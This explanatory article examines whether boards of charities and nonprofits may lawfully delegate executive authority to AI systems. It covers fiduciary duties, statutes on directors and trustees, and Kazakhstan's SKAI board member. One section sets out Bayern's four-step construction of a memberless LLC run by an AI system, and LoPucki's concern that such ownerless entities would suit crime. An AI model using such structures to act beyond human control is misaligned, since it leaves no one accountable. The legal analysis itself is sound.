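# Whether executive authority in public-benefit organisations can be delegated to AI systems

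## What is executive authority in a public-benefit organisation?

A public-benefit organisation must serve a public purpose instead of enriching owners. Examples include charities, charitable trusts, nonprofit corporations and some public funds. They run hospitals, universities, museums and animal shelters, and many exist mainly to give money away. In 2024, 32,661 charities in England and Wales reported making grants, totalling £17.84 billion, according to UK Fundraising's *Charity Commission issues new grant-making guidance* (2026). Executive authority is the power to make decisions that bind such an organisation: to spend, sign contracts, hire, dismiss and set priorities.

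Until recently only people could exercise that power, alone or in committees. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, can now do parts of the work, and a board could in principle hand them more. This raises three separate questions: whether the law permits it, whether AI systems would do the job well and whether anyone ought to allow it.

### A fixed purpose and no owners

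Under the Charities Act 2011, which applies in England and Wales, a purpose is charitable only if it falls within a list in the statute and is for the public benefit. Founders write the purpose into the governing document (a trust deed, constitution or articles). The Charity Commission's *The essential trustee* explains that charities can usually modify or add to their purposes but usually cannot replace them outright, and that most need the Commission's permission for any change.

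A nonprofit can earn a surplus and pay reasonable wages but, unlike a privately owned shop, it cannot hand its earnings or assets to the people who control it. Economists call this the nondistribution constraint. English charity law goes further and usually bars trustees from taking any payment for their service beyond expenses.

The people a public-benefit organisation serves also have little control over it. According to the *Guide to Nonprofit Governance 2025* by the American law firm Weil (2025), shareholders can sue a company's directors on the company's behalf, but no private person has an equivalent right against a nonprofit board that neglects its purpose. Attorneys general and charity regulators are responsible for enforcement. *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025) describes students who sue their universities to make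 them divest from a country or industry. American courts routinely dismiss these cases because the students lack standing, the right to bring a case. Many nonprofit boards also choose their own new members, so the people the organisation's money is meant for can seldom remove those who control it.

The public benefit corporation sounds like a member of the same family but has shareholders. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, it is a business whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit that the company's charter names and the interests of people whom its conduct affects. Shareholders still elect the board and collect dividends, and those with a large enough stake can sue if the directors neglect the balance. (In New York the same phrase means something else again, a state-created body such as the Metropolitan Transportation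 Authority.)

### Who decides, and under what duties

*Agents Without Principals*, a comparison of nonprofit and business firms, observes that even without shareholders, somebody has to choose objectives, manage money and staff, and deal with the outside world. A board holds this responsibility at the top of the organisation. American nonprofit corporations call board members directors. In England and Wales they are charity trustees, meaning everyone with general control and management of a charity's administration, whatever their title. Trustees act as a group, and NCVO's *What is a trustee?*, a guide from the umbrella body for English charities, says that none of them has authority to act alone unless the board has given it. Nearly a million people across the UK volunteer as trustees, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Top 10 Tips For Charity Trustees* (2026).

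In a small charity the trustees may do everything themselves. Larger ones employ a chief executive and staff, and there, as Weil puts it, directors direct and managers manage. The board hires and can replace the chief executive, settles strategy, and approves the budget and any large transaction. The chief executive runs the organisation from day to day, often under a written "delegation of authority". Under this document, the chief executive might be able to approve anything already in the budget, or any item below a set sum, and have to refer the rest to the board. The board's own authority comes from the law and the governing documents. It delegates part of that authority to the chief executive but keeps the duty to oversee the chief executive's conduct.

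Board members and senior officers are fiduciaries, which means they hold power over another's interests and must use it loyally and with care. American lawyers usually group fiduciary duties into three categories.

- **Care** is the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would give in the same position. A director who votes to buy a building without reading the survey falls short of it.
- **Loyalty** means acting in good faith for the organisation's best interests. A trustee breaches it by steering a contract to a friend whose firm charges more, which is one of the illustrations of bad faith in the Charity Commission's *Decision-making for charity trustees*.
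- **Obedience** binds the board to the purpose. The trustees of a donkey sanctuary may not spend its money on a youth theatre, however good the theatre.

The Charity Commission's own list runs to six duties and covers much the same ground.

Loyalty is the hardest of these duties to define, because a charity has no owner to be loyal to. Aprill and Horwitz hold that the duty runs to the charity "in light of its purposes". In their example, a student on a university's board fails in her duty if she votes as the students' delegate, even though the university exists to teach them. She has to vote for what best advances the university's purposes. On this reading, loyalty and obedience are nearly the same duty. This reading also means that a charity's fiduciary cannot simply take instructions from a client, as a stockbroker might, but has to work out what an abstract purpose requires in circumstances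 the founders may never have imagined.

### Tasks, discretions and offices

Suppose a charity wants to sell a disused hall. A surveyor values it and an estate agent collects bids. They are performing tasks, which they may do well or badly, but someone else has set the goal. Choosing among the bids is a discretion, a choice that the law leaves to the decision-maker's judgement within bounds. Usually the trustees must get the best price. But in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), the law lecturer Lloyd Brown cites *Buttle v Saunders*, an English case of 1950 in which the court recognised that trustees may sometimes reasonably refuse a higher offer. He suggests they might do so because the top bidder is in financial trouble or would be embarrassing to be associated with. The Charity Commission accepts that more than one option can be in a charity's best interests. It asks whether a reasonable board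 could have reached the decision, and whether the trustees informed themselves, weighed the relevant factors and ignored the irrelevant ones.

This discretion comes from the trustees' office. Trustees bear the burdens of that office whether or not they act. A trustee who missed the meeting about the hall shares responsibility for the sale with those who voted for it.

English law already distinguishes between carrying out a decision and making one. Under Part IV of the Trustee Act 2000, the trustees of a charitable trust may have an agent carry out a decision they have taken. They may also delegate investment functions, and there the agent often does make decisions. Many charities' governing documents give trustees wider powers to let staff or committees decide. In each case, delegation means that the trustees let someone else use a power but remain answerable for the result. The Charity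 Commission tells trustees to put the limits in writing and to keep high-risk and unusual decisions for themselves.

Brown would confine AI systems to operational tasks such as record-keeping, monitoring and analysis. Whether a piece of work is only a task depends on what is left to decide once it is done. This limit is easy to apply to a system that takes minutes at meetings, but harder to apply to one that reads 400 grant applications and shows the board the best 20. On paper, the system has done a task and the trustees have exercised their discretion, but 380 applicants have lost their chance before any trustee saw their names.

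### Five degrees of transfer

An organisation can give an AI system authority by degrees. This section illustrates the degrees with an imaginary charity that makes small hardship grants to families, where the AI system and the work stay the same throughout.

| Degree | What happens at the charity | If no person does anything |
|---|---|---|
| It advises | The system summarises applications and suggests which look strongest; the trustees choose | No grant goes out |
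| It drafts for approval | The system prepares each award or refusal; a grants officer signs it or sends it back | No grant goes out |
| It acts within limits | The system pays up to £500 to families who meet written criteria and refers other cases to staff | Small grants go out and the rest wait |
| It decides unless a human objects | The system settles the whole monthly list and pays it after five days unless a trustee blocks an entry | Every grant on the list goes out |
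| It holds the office | The system is itself a trustee or the chief executive and makes awards by virtue of that position | The system's decision stands |

The right-hand column matters because boards are busy and mostly part-time. If a board neglects a system at the second degree, a backlog builds up and somebody will complain. At the fourth degree, payments still go out, and the board's neglect looks the same as consent.

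Most charities now use AI in some form, according to the Charity Digital Skills Report 2026, as cited in Mondaq's *Trustee Duties In The Age Of AI*. The uses that the article describes, such as fundraising copy, board papers and donor analysis, fall within the first two degrees. Regulators see risks even in these uses. The Charity Commission's *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that trustees may breach their duties if they make a critical decision on AI-generated advice alone, without reasonable independent checks. The Fundraising Regulator holds charities accountable for any appeal that AI wrote in whole or in part. Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026) reports that Britain's Pensions Regulator expects pension trustees, who face a similar problem, to know which decisions an AI system may influence and how a person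 can override it.

Engineers have graded automation this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The scale closest to the five degrees is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which classifies an agent by its user's role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent. A *consultant* offers preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs clearance for something risky, and an *observer* watches.

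Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make an able agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. A charity's board has the same choice. Good evidence that a system picks deserving families would be a reason to trust its suggestions, but would not by itself settle how much authority the trustees should give it.

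Their scale of autonomy has no counterpart to the fifth degree, holding office, because office is a legal status rather than a level of autonomy. An AI agent could run the entire hardship fund while people only watched, and the trustees would still hold every office and answer for every payment. A charity might also name an AI system as a director but have its staff dictate each of the system's votes, which would give it office with hardly any autonomy. Company and charity law generally reserve such positions for humans or other legal persons. Strictly speaking, only the third and fourth degrees are delegation. At the first two, people still make each decision, at least formally, and at the fifth the AI system would hold the power in its own right.

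### Sentience, moral agency and personhood

Disputes about the fifth degree often depend on what kind of thing an AI system is. A being is *conscious* if it has any experience at all or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be it. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as comfort or pain. A creature that saw colours but never felt good or bad would be conscious without being sentient, though nobody knows whether such a creature exists. *Moral agency* is the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which makes blame fair. *Legal personhood* is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties, for instance by owning land or entering a contract.

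A healthy adult human has all four, so they are easy to confuse. A corporation is a legal person but feels nothing. A dog can suffer but is not a legal person, and few people think it can do moral wrong. A newborn baby is sentient and a legal person but not yet a moral agent. Legal personhood varies even among charities. An English charitable company is a legal person and can own its premises, but a charitable trust is not, so its trustees hold the land and sign the contracts themselves.

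None of these is the same as intelligence, or as "agency" in the engineers' sense. Feng and colleagues use that word for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they concede that some people deny that artificial systems have true intentions. An AI agent with tools and a budget has agency in this limited sense whether or not it feels anything or understands why fraud is wrong. AI systems currently have no legal personhood, and whether any of them is or could be sentient is disputed. Brown maintains that fiduciary status requires both legal personality and a human moral conscience. A legislature could grant AI systems legal personality by statute, but it could not give them a human moral conscience that way.

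## May an AI system lawfully hold office or use a board's powers?

Statutes on who may run an organisation seldom mention AI, but their ordinary terms for an office-holder exclude it. An "individual" or "natural person" is a human being, while a "person" can also be a company or another body with legal personhood. An AI system is none of these, so it cannot itself hold an office reserved for individuals or persons. But where a statute requires only a "person", a company can hold the office, and it may use software to make its decisions. Office-holders can also delegate. The harder legal questions concern these two possibilities.

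### Directors

Washington State has the plainest rule. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Qualification of directors* (2021), a director of a nonprofit corporation "must be an individual". The Revised Code of Washington's *Washington Nonprofit Corporation Act* equates an individual with a natural person and describes the board as a body of individuals. A nonprofit's articles may add qualifications, but the section does not let them remove this one. A food bank in Seattle therefore cannot elect an AI system or a company to its board.

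Canadian law has the same effect. Wilson (2025), in *Assistant or Authority*, concludes that the Canada Business Corporations Act rules out AI directors because a director must be "an individual", and she finds similar provisions in many provincial statutes. That Act governs businesses, but the federal statute for nonprofits also disqualifies anyone who is not an individual.

Delaware requires board members to be human but, read literally, its law lets a nonprofit's founders replace that rule. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, each member of a board "shall be a natural person". Delaware nonprofits incorporate under the same law as businesses, usually as nonstock corporations, which have no shareholders. For nonstock corporations, section 141(j) allows the founding certificate to have the corporation managed "in a manner different from that provided in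 this section", and the natural-person rule is part of that section.

It is doubtful that founders could replace the board with software. Section 141(a) lets a certificate transfer the board's powers to a "person or persons", and a court would probably read the two subsections together. To allow the replacement, the court would also have to accept that founders can put charitable money under the control of something that owes no duties and that nobody can sue.

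British law is looser. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only that a company have at least one director who is a natural person. Once it does, any other legal person can be a director too, as the Act's official explanatory note confirms. Before that Act, Britain had no restriction on corporate directors, according to a 2017 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs. In separate work with Todd Henderson of the Chicago Law School, the post's author favours letting companies called "Board Service Providers" sit on boards or, preferably, replace them.

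Parliament, however, has been moving slowly towards requiring directors to be natural persons. A 2015 statute provided for a new section 156A, which would void the appointment of any other kind of director and make the attempt a criminal offence. Existing corporate directors would cease to hold office after a year unless ministers had made an exception for them. By August 2026 the section was in force only "for specified purposes". Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors*, a law firm's guide, describes corporate directors as still permissible.

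For now, company law would let an English charitable company appoint one human director and two corporate directors that vote as an AI system recommends. The human could lose every vote. Each corporate director would still be a legal person with duties to the charity and, if it were a British company, would need a human director of its own. The arrangement moves people one step back from the decision without removing them. (Some American bills would void AI appointments expressly.)

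### Officers and chief executives

The same statutes regulate officers much less closely. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws or the board and does not require them to be natural persons. Its provision for an officer's death suggests a human officer, but it also allows one "person" to hold several offices, and that term can include a company.

Washington law is unclear on whether a nonprofit's officers must be human. The Revised Code of Washington's *Officers* (2021) gives every nonprofit a president, a secretary and a treasurer, and forbids "the same individual" to be both president and secretary, which assumes that officers are human. Yet the Act defines an officer as a "person", a term that includes entities, and its explicit rule about directors has no equivalent for officers. Under the Canada Business Corporations Act, directors may appoint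 "persons of full capacity" as officers. British company law does not require a chief executive, so the board usually creates the post and grants its powers.

This silence is more useful to companies than to AI systems. A nonprofit could hire a management company as its chief executive, and that company could use AI agents for most of the work. A Delaware nonprofit could also leave the chief executive's post empty, because under section 142 a failure to elect officers does not dissolve the corporation "or otherwise affect" it. The board could then delegate the daily work to an AI agent in writing.

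An organisation could call an AI agent its "chief executive" in its bylaws, but the agent still could not accept an appointment, sign an employment contract or owe a duty of loyalty. In substance, the bylaw would delegate powers to the agent, and whether it was valid would depend on how much the board may delegate.

### Trustees and the rule against delegation

The law does not generally require trustees to be human, and banks and trust companies have long served as trustees. The obstacle for an AI system is again legal personhood, because a trustee must own the trust's property. The more practical issue is how much of the work a validly appointed trustee may delegate, and the law on this has changed a great deal.

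The older rule was that a person chosen for their judgement had to use it themselves. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* traces the American version through the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, from 1957, gave trustees a duty not to delegate acts they could reasonably be required to perform personally. Its commentary treated handing over investment decisions as generally improper.

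Modern finance made that hard to sustain. Under the old "prudent man" standard, which goes back to a Massachusetts case of 1830, courts judged investments one at a time. The prudent investor rule, which the Restatement (Third) adopted in 1992, has them judge the whole portfolio, and few amateur trustees can manage a portfolio well. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act followed in 1994, and most American states have enacted it. Section 9 lets trustees delegate investment and management functions if they use reasonable care, skill and caution in:

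- choosing the agent
- setting the scope and terms of the delegation
- reviewing the agent's actions from time to time

Trustees who do all this are generally not liable for the agent's decisions. Palkowski cites a 2005 Pennsylvania case, *In re Estate of Cooper*, for this. A different uniform act sets a similar rule for the investment funds of incorporated charities.

English law also began with a ban on delegation and then relaxed it, but less for charitable trusts than for private ones. Section 11 of the Trustee Act 2000 allows trustees to authorise "any person" to exercise their delegable functions as their agent. Trustees of a private trust may delegate every function except those on a short list, which includes deciding who gets the money. Trustees of a charitable trust may delegate only carrying out their decisions, investing (which includes managing land held as an investment), fundraising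 other than through a trade that is integral to the charity's purpose, and any other function that a minister adds by order.

Choosing whom to help is not on the list. Suppose the imaginary hardship charity is a trust whose deed gives no wider power to delegate. Its trustees may have an agent pay £500 to every family with an income below a figure they have fixed, because the agent is carrying out their decision. They may not tell the agent to pay the families it considers most deserving. A criterion such as "serious need" falls between these cases, and the more interpretation it requires, the harder it is to say that the trustees have already decided. Charitable companies are governed by their articles instead of this list, and the articles often allow more delegation.

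### Can software be a delegate?

Palkowski argues that an AI system can probably be an agent under the American Act. The Act does not define "agent" or require credentials, and he finds no state or federal provision that bars AI systems from the role. Courts applying section 9 examine how the trustee chose, instructed and supervised the agent, and pay little attention to what kind of agent it was. Trustees would have to investigate the system's record, data and vendor, specify which assets and risks it may take on, and check it again after each update. He concedes that trustees would find it harder to prove they had chosen prudently if the system were opaque.

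Brown reads the English Act the opposite way. In his view the law assumes that a delegate is a legal person able to bear responsibility, so an AI system cannot hold a trustee's discretion, whatever its abilities. He adds that a system's investment tips would not count as the "proper advice" that trustees must obtain, because an adviser needs a licence under financial services law. (He has a further argument from conscience, which does not depend on the wording of the Act.)

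Brown's reading fits the statutes better. Section 15 of the English Act requires a written agreement before an agent takes over asset management, and software cannot be a party to one. Palkowski relies on the American Act's silence about what an agent is, but that Act makes an agent owe the trust a duty of reasonable care, and an agent who accepts a delegation submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. An AI system can neither owe such a duty nor submit to a court's jurisdiction. If it still counted as the agent, careful trustees would escape liability for its decisions, and the charity would have no agent to sue in their place.

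The general law of agency also supports Brown. Under a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a computer program is an instrumentality of the person who uses it and can be neither a principal nor an agent. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

Recent cases fit this view. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "remarkable". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court held a company to its algorithm's trades even though no human had foreseen them. In 2024, an American court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday had become an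 employer's agent through the AI hiring tool it supplied, but the alleged agent was the company, not the tool.

The law is not entirely settled on when an AI agent's actions could bind its user. Blycha and colleagues quote a November 2026 filing in which the AI developer Anthropic warned investors that this is "unclear". Still, a charity whose AI agent orders 10,000 blankets should expect to pay for them, because the order is the charity's own if the agent is a tool.

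A board can avoid much of the dispute by delegating to the firm that runs the system. The firm can sign an agreement, owe duties and pay damages, and the system becomes the firm's tool. This settles who the delegate is, but does not expand the powers that the law lets a charity delegate.

### How much a nonprofit board may give away

Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Board of directors* (2021), all corporate powers must be exercised "by or under the authority of" the board, and the corporation's affairs stay subject to the board's oversight. Staff acting under that authority can sign leases, hire nurses and award grants without a board vote, and the section does not forbid them to use software for any of this. There is an exception for powers that the articles or bylaws reserve to the members or to "other persons". A sponsoring church could hold such a power, but an AI system probably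 could not. Although the Act's definition of a person is not limited to the individuals and entities it lists, a court would be unlikely to extend it to something that cannot hold rights or duties.

Boards may also delegate their own powers to committees. *Beyond the Board*, Klimon's survey of American nonprofit law, finds that a committee can usually exercise almost all of a board's authority, but that the full board must typically decide on mergers, dissolution, the sale of all the assets, appointments to the board and changes to the governing documents. Normally, only directors may sit on a committee with board powers. In Delaware one director is enough, so a board of nine could delegate nearly all its powers to a single human director who works with an AI system.

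Several states relax the directors-only rule. According to Klimon, Minnesota lets non-directors serve unless the articles or bylaws forbid it, Texas allows religious institutions to fill a management committee with them, and Illinois permits committees of outsiders to handle the nomination and election of directors. These exceptions exist to admit people such as financial experts or independent members of a pay committee, and they do not remove the requirement that members be people.

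A nonprofit can go further and replace the board for some or all purposes. About 25 states have adopted a 1987 model law that lets the articles give board powers to "a person or persons". Klimon notes that the recipient might be a management company, and stresses that, unlike ordinary delegation, this reassigns responsibility permanently. The recipient takes on the directors' duties, and the directors are relieved of them to the same extent. The District of Columbia has a later version, the "designated body", whose members have directors' rights and duties. In Virginia, the members or directors can sometimes abolish the board by unanimous agreement and transfer its powers to someone else.

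An AI system is a poor fit for all of these structures because each transfers a duty from one party to another, and an AI system cannot receive a duty. If a court let the articles name software as the recipient, the directors would shed their duties and nobody would acquire them. To avoid this, a court could hold the transfer ineffective and leave the directors in charge.

A director also cannot simply give an AI system her vote. Charity directors generally may not vote by proxy, although Virginia is again an exception. In Delaware, a director may consent in advance to an action that will take effect when some event occurs, but Delaware Code section 141(f) limits the delay to 60 days and lets her withdraw the consent before then. She could approve a grant now on condition that an automated check of the applicant's accounts finds no problems, but she could not use the same section to approve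 whatever a system picks next year.

### When reliance becomes abdication

A board can formally keep its powers and still fail to exercise them. In the English case of *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees of a family trust signed whatever the settlor, its creator, put in front of them, not realising that they had any choice. The court set their decisions aside because they had never exercised their discretion. A grants committee that approves an AI system's list unread is in a fairly similar position. Calling the system a tool does not help the committee, because it means the committee had to make the decision itself and failed to do so.

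Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code nonetheless protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records and on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also covers reliance on any "other person" whom the corporation selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's expert competence. An AI system is not such a person. Its forecast may still come within the section if the finance director presents it as her own report, but then the protection depends on her. A director who knows that the finance director pasted in the forecast without checking it will struggle to claim good faith.

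Directors have to read some material themselves. Blycha and colleagues cite *ASIC v Healey*, a 2011 Australian case about the Centro property group, whose directors had approved accounts that classed very large short-term debts as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error. The court held that the directors should have caught it, because they knew about the debts and had a duty to read and understand the accounts. A court would probably have little sympathy for a board that blamed an AI summary for the same mistake.

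A board's duty of oversight covers what happens after it delegates. In Delaware the duty comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996, and *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) shows what it can require. Three people died after listeria contaminated the products of Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report dangers, so warnings that reached management never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the risks central to the business, and then pay attention to it.

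*Marchand* concerned a business, and the court decided only that the case could proceed, but its reasoning applies easily to a charity. Awarding grants is as central to a grant-making foundation as food safety was to Blue Bell. By the same reasoning, a board that let an AI agent award grants would need regular reports on what the agent had paid and refused, a way for complaints and errors to reach the directors, and somebody with the power to stop it. Boards may have less choice than they suppose about whether to start using AI agents. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use them without approval, and argue that directors ought to know about it.

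This may not restrain a board much in practice. Oversight claims are notoriously hard to win because the claimant has to show bad faith, and having a monitoring system, even one that works badly, is usually enough to defeat them. *Marchand* was also a shareholder's suit, and a charity has no shareholders. The law does not set a maximum share of decisions that an AI system may make. A board that delegates many decisions and reviews the results carefully is at less legal risk than one that delegates a few and never reviews them.

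### A company with nobody in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a four-step way to do without a board. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in an operating agreement. An LLC needs no board of directors, so the rule that directors must be natural persons does not apply.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
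2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will act as a particular AI system determines.
3. She transfers money to the company, along with whatever else the system needs, such as servers.
4. She resigns as a member. The company still exists, and its operating agreement still gives legal effect to the system's outputs.

The AI system never becomes a legal person. The company owns the money and makes the contracts, while the system determines what the company does. According to Blycha and colleagues, Bayern claims that existing LLC statutes already permit this arrangement.

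The obvious objection is that under the revised uniform LLC act, which many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that an operating agreement may be able to override that rule. If it cannot, two such companies could own each other, so that each would always have a member. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer denies that current LLC law gives AI systems this route to the equivalent of personhood. Legislators gave members freedom to arrange their own affairs, and only an ambitious reading would extend that freedom to leaving a company with no members.

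Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts that the construction works and is alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argues that entities with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest helps most. He also doubts that governments could stop them, because American states often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for registration fees. Scherer and LoPucki disagree about the law, but neither thinks the result desirable.

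Some legislatures have since legally recognised organisations that run partly on code. Since 2021, Wyoming has let a "decentralized autonomous organization", whose members typically make decisions through blockchain software, form an LLC. In 2024 it added a nonprofit version, which must have at least 100 members, whereas Bayern's company has none. Blycha and colleagues point out that the law recognises the organisation, not any autonomous system inside it, and that these organisations still need human input and registration.

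For a charity, Bayern's construction meets a legal obstacle at the first step. Under guidance from 2021, the American tax authority recognises a free-standing LLC as a tax-exempt charity only if its members are themselves charities or public bodies, so an individual founder does not qualify. The member that resigns at the fourth step would have to be another charity, and its directors would have to explain how giving up control of charitable money served that charity's purpose. A state attorney general could go to court to protect the assets. A founder could instead form an ordinary LLC with charitable aims but no tax exemption, though donors would then get no tax deduction.

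English law is even more restrictive. A charitable company must have a human director. A charitable trust does not fail when it has no trustees left, because the court or the Charity Commission can appoint new ones. Someone who set up the AI system and kept practical control of the charity might also legally be a charity trustee, regardless of how she was described in the documents.

A founder who wants software to run a charity would find it much easier to appoint the human directors that the statute requires and have them delegate nearly everything to the software. The charity would keep its tax status and satisfy the law on individual directors. The main legal limits would be the decisions reserved for the board and the duty of oversight, and a regulator would have to discover a breach before it could enforce either.

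## What have AI systems been given to run, and how did they do?

Kazakhstan's government has put an AI system on the board of a national fund, although the country's company law reserves directorships for individuals. As far as outsiders can tell, the system has very little power despite its prominent title. AI agents at some small charities do a good deal of work, but a human holds the office and signs it off.

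### A seat on the board of a national fund

The fund is Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the Kazakh state's stakes in large companies. The country's president puts its assets at $96 billion (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). It is a joint-stock company owned entirely by the government, so it is not a charity, but it manages public wealth for the country's benefit.

Its AI system is SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). The government elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025, and a week later Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, to analyse regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other fund documents. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies, so that the data stay in the country.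 The fund's chief executive at the time, Nurlan Zhakupov, called the appointment "a quantum leap" after which people and technology would make decisions together.

According to Marabai in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, a Euronews report from that autumn, SKAI's vote was to cover strategic, financial and governance matters. The fund's board sets the terms of bond issues, approves buy-backs of the fund's securities and decides whether to buy or sell stakes of 10% or more in other companies.

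SKAI's first meeting was less dramatic. In the official account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI told the board that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and would comfortably exceed the annual plan. A finance director could have read out the same figures. The account describes no vote. (It also compares the year's 7,227 contracts with "414 contracts with 516 producers" a year earlier. That looks like a slip, though it could be the press office's and not SKAI's.)

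By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings. The fund's managing director for digitalisation explained the procedure at a government briefing, which the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ covered in *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). Each meeting has three to seven items. SKAI gives a written or spoken conclusion on each and votes accordingly. The fund was still working on SKAI's Kazakh pronunciation.

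The annual report confirms the number. The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists SKAI as attending six of the seven meetings held after its election. Only five of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 took place in person. In the other 16, the directors voted by ballot without meeting, which matters for the law. SKAI must therefore have taken part in at least one ballot.

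Samruk-Kazyna has been inconsistent about what sort of director SKAI is. The fund notified the stock exchange, KASE, that SKAI was an independent director, but the list of eight board members it later published describes SKAI simply as a member and counts four independent directors, all human. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) also includes SKAI in the total, stating that the board "consists of eight people" although it had seven people and SKAI.

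### Was the appointment lawful?

An AI system probably cannot serve as a director of Kazakhstan's national fund or take over a director's functions. Article 54 of the country's law on joint-stock companies provides that "an individual only may be a member of the board of directors", in the English translation on Adilet, the state's legal database. It also forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else. Article 2 applies the law to the national fund unless the fund's statute provides otherwise.

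Samruk-Kazyna believes that its statute overrides the rule that directors must be individuals. When QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, questioned the appointment of an AI system to the fund's board, the fund cited a provision under which the board consists of a chair and members "elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), the lawyer Yersain Ospanov points out that this provision settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. If it overrode the rule about individuals, the government could also elect companies to the board, which Kazakhstan's company law does not allow. Ospanov says only that current law does not envisage an AI director, but the wording of the law excludes one more clearly than that.

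Kazakhstan's financial regulator wrote that only a natural person can be a director, and that this rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and bears personal and fiduciary responsibility. QAMS published the regulator's letter in January 2026, and the Russian news agency TASS reported it under the headline "Kazakhstan finds precedent of appointing AI as company manager unlawful" (*В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*).

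SKAI would probably not qualify as independent even if the law allowed software to. The statute excludes anyone affiliated with the company or subordinate to its officials. SKAI runs on a subsidiary's computer, the fund's staff maintain it, and the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model. A person with those ties would work for the fund or its shareholder.

The regulator's letter has had no visible effect, and Samruk-Kazyna still listed SKAI on its board page in late August 2026. One reason may be that hardly anyone can sue. Under article 58, a director can challenge a board decision that breached the required procedure, but only if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms its interests or the company's, but the only shareholder is the government, which made the appointment. Minority investors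 in the fund's subsidiaries own no part of the fund itself, so they are also badly placed to sue. QAMS has asked the prosecutor general for a legal opinion instead.

Ospanov is more concerned about whether the decisions SKAI votes on are legally valid. Software cannot sign a ballot. If a member of staff signs for it, or chooses which papers to upload and how to configure it, a court might conclude that this person was exercising a director's functions, which article 54 forbids directors to delegate. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards a quorum. He advises investors dealing with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision on these grounds.

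The question may reopen anyway. On 1 December 2026 President Tokayev criticised the fund for ineffective boards and overlapping management posts, and gave the government a month to propose reforms. The fund got a new chief executive the same day.

### Has SKAI's vote decided anything?

At the January briefing, the fund's official said that SKAI, like the other directors, had voted in favour of practically every item. This is one official's spoken summary, and a fuller record should exist because Kazakh law requires the minutes of in-person meetings to record how each director voted on each item. The company keeps those minutes, however, and the law gives access to directors but not to the public. The annual report gives SKAI's attendance but not its votes.

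The board's size and voting rules also limited what SKAI could have done. Each director has one vote, and a simple majority decides. When SKAI joined, there were six human directors. A seventh joined in December but attended none of the year's remaining meetings. If all six of the others voted, SKAI's vote could have carried a motion only when they split three to three. If they all agreed, as the official's summary suggests they nearly always did, its vote made no difference.

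SKAI also does not sit on the committees where directors examine proposals in detail. The audit committee and the committee on nominations and pay had only human members at the end of 2025. The annual report says the board uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare "recommendations to support decision-making". SKAI therefore appears to work at the first degree of the five-degree scale illustrated by the hardship charity, although its title corresponds to the fifth.

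The fund argues that an accurate and independent analyst like SKAI reduces the influence of "human factors". SKAI's voting record is weak evidence for or against this claim. Boards usually vote unanimously because management withdraws or amends contentious proposals beforehand, so a sound adviser might also vote yes nearly every time. SKAI's written conclusions would be much better evidence. If the fund published them before each vote, outsiders could check whether SKAI found problems that the human directors had missed, and whether anyone changed a proposal as a result.

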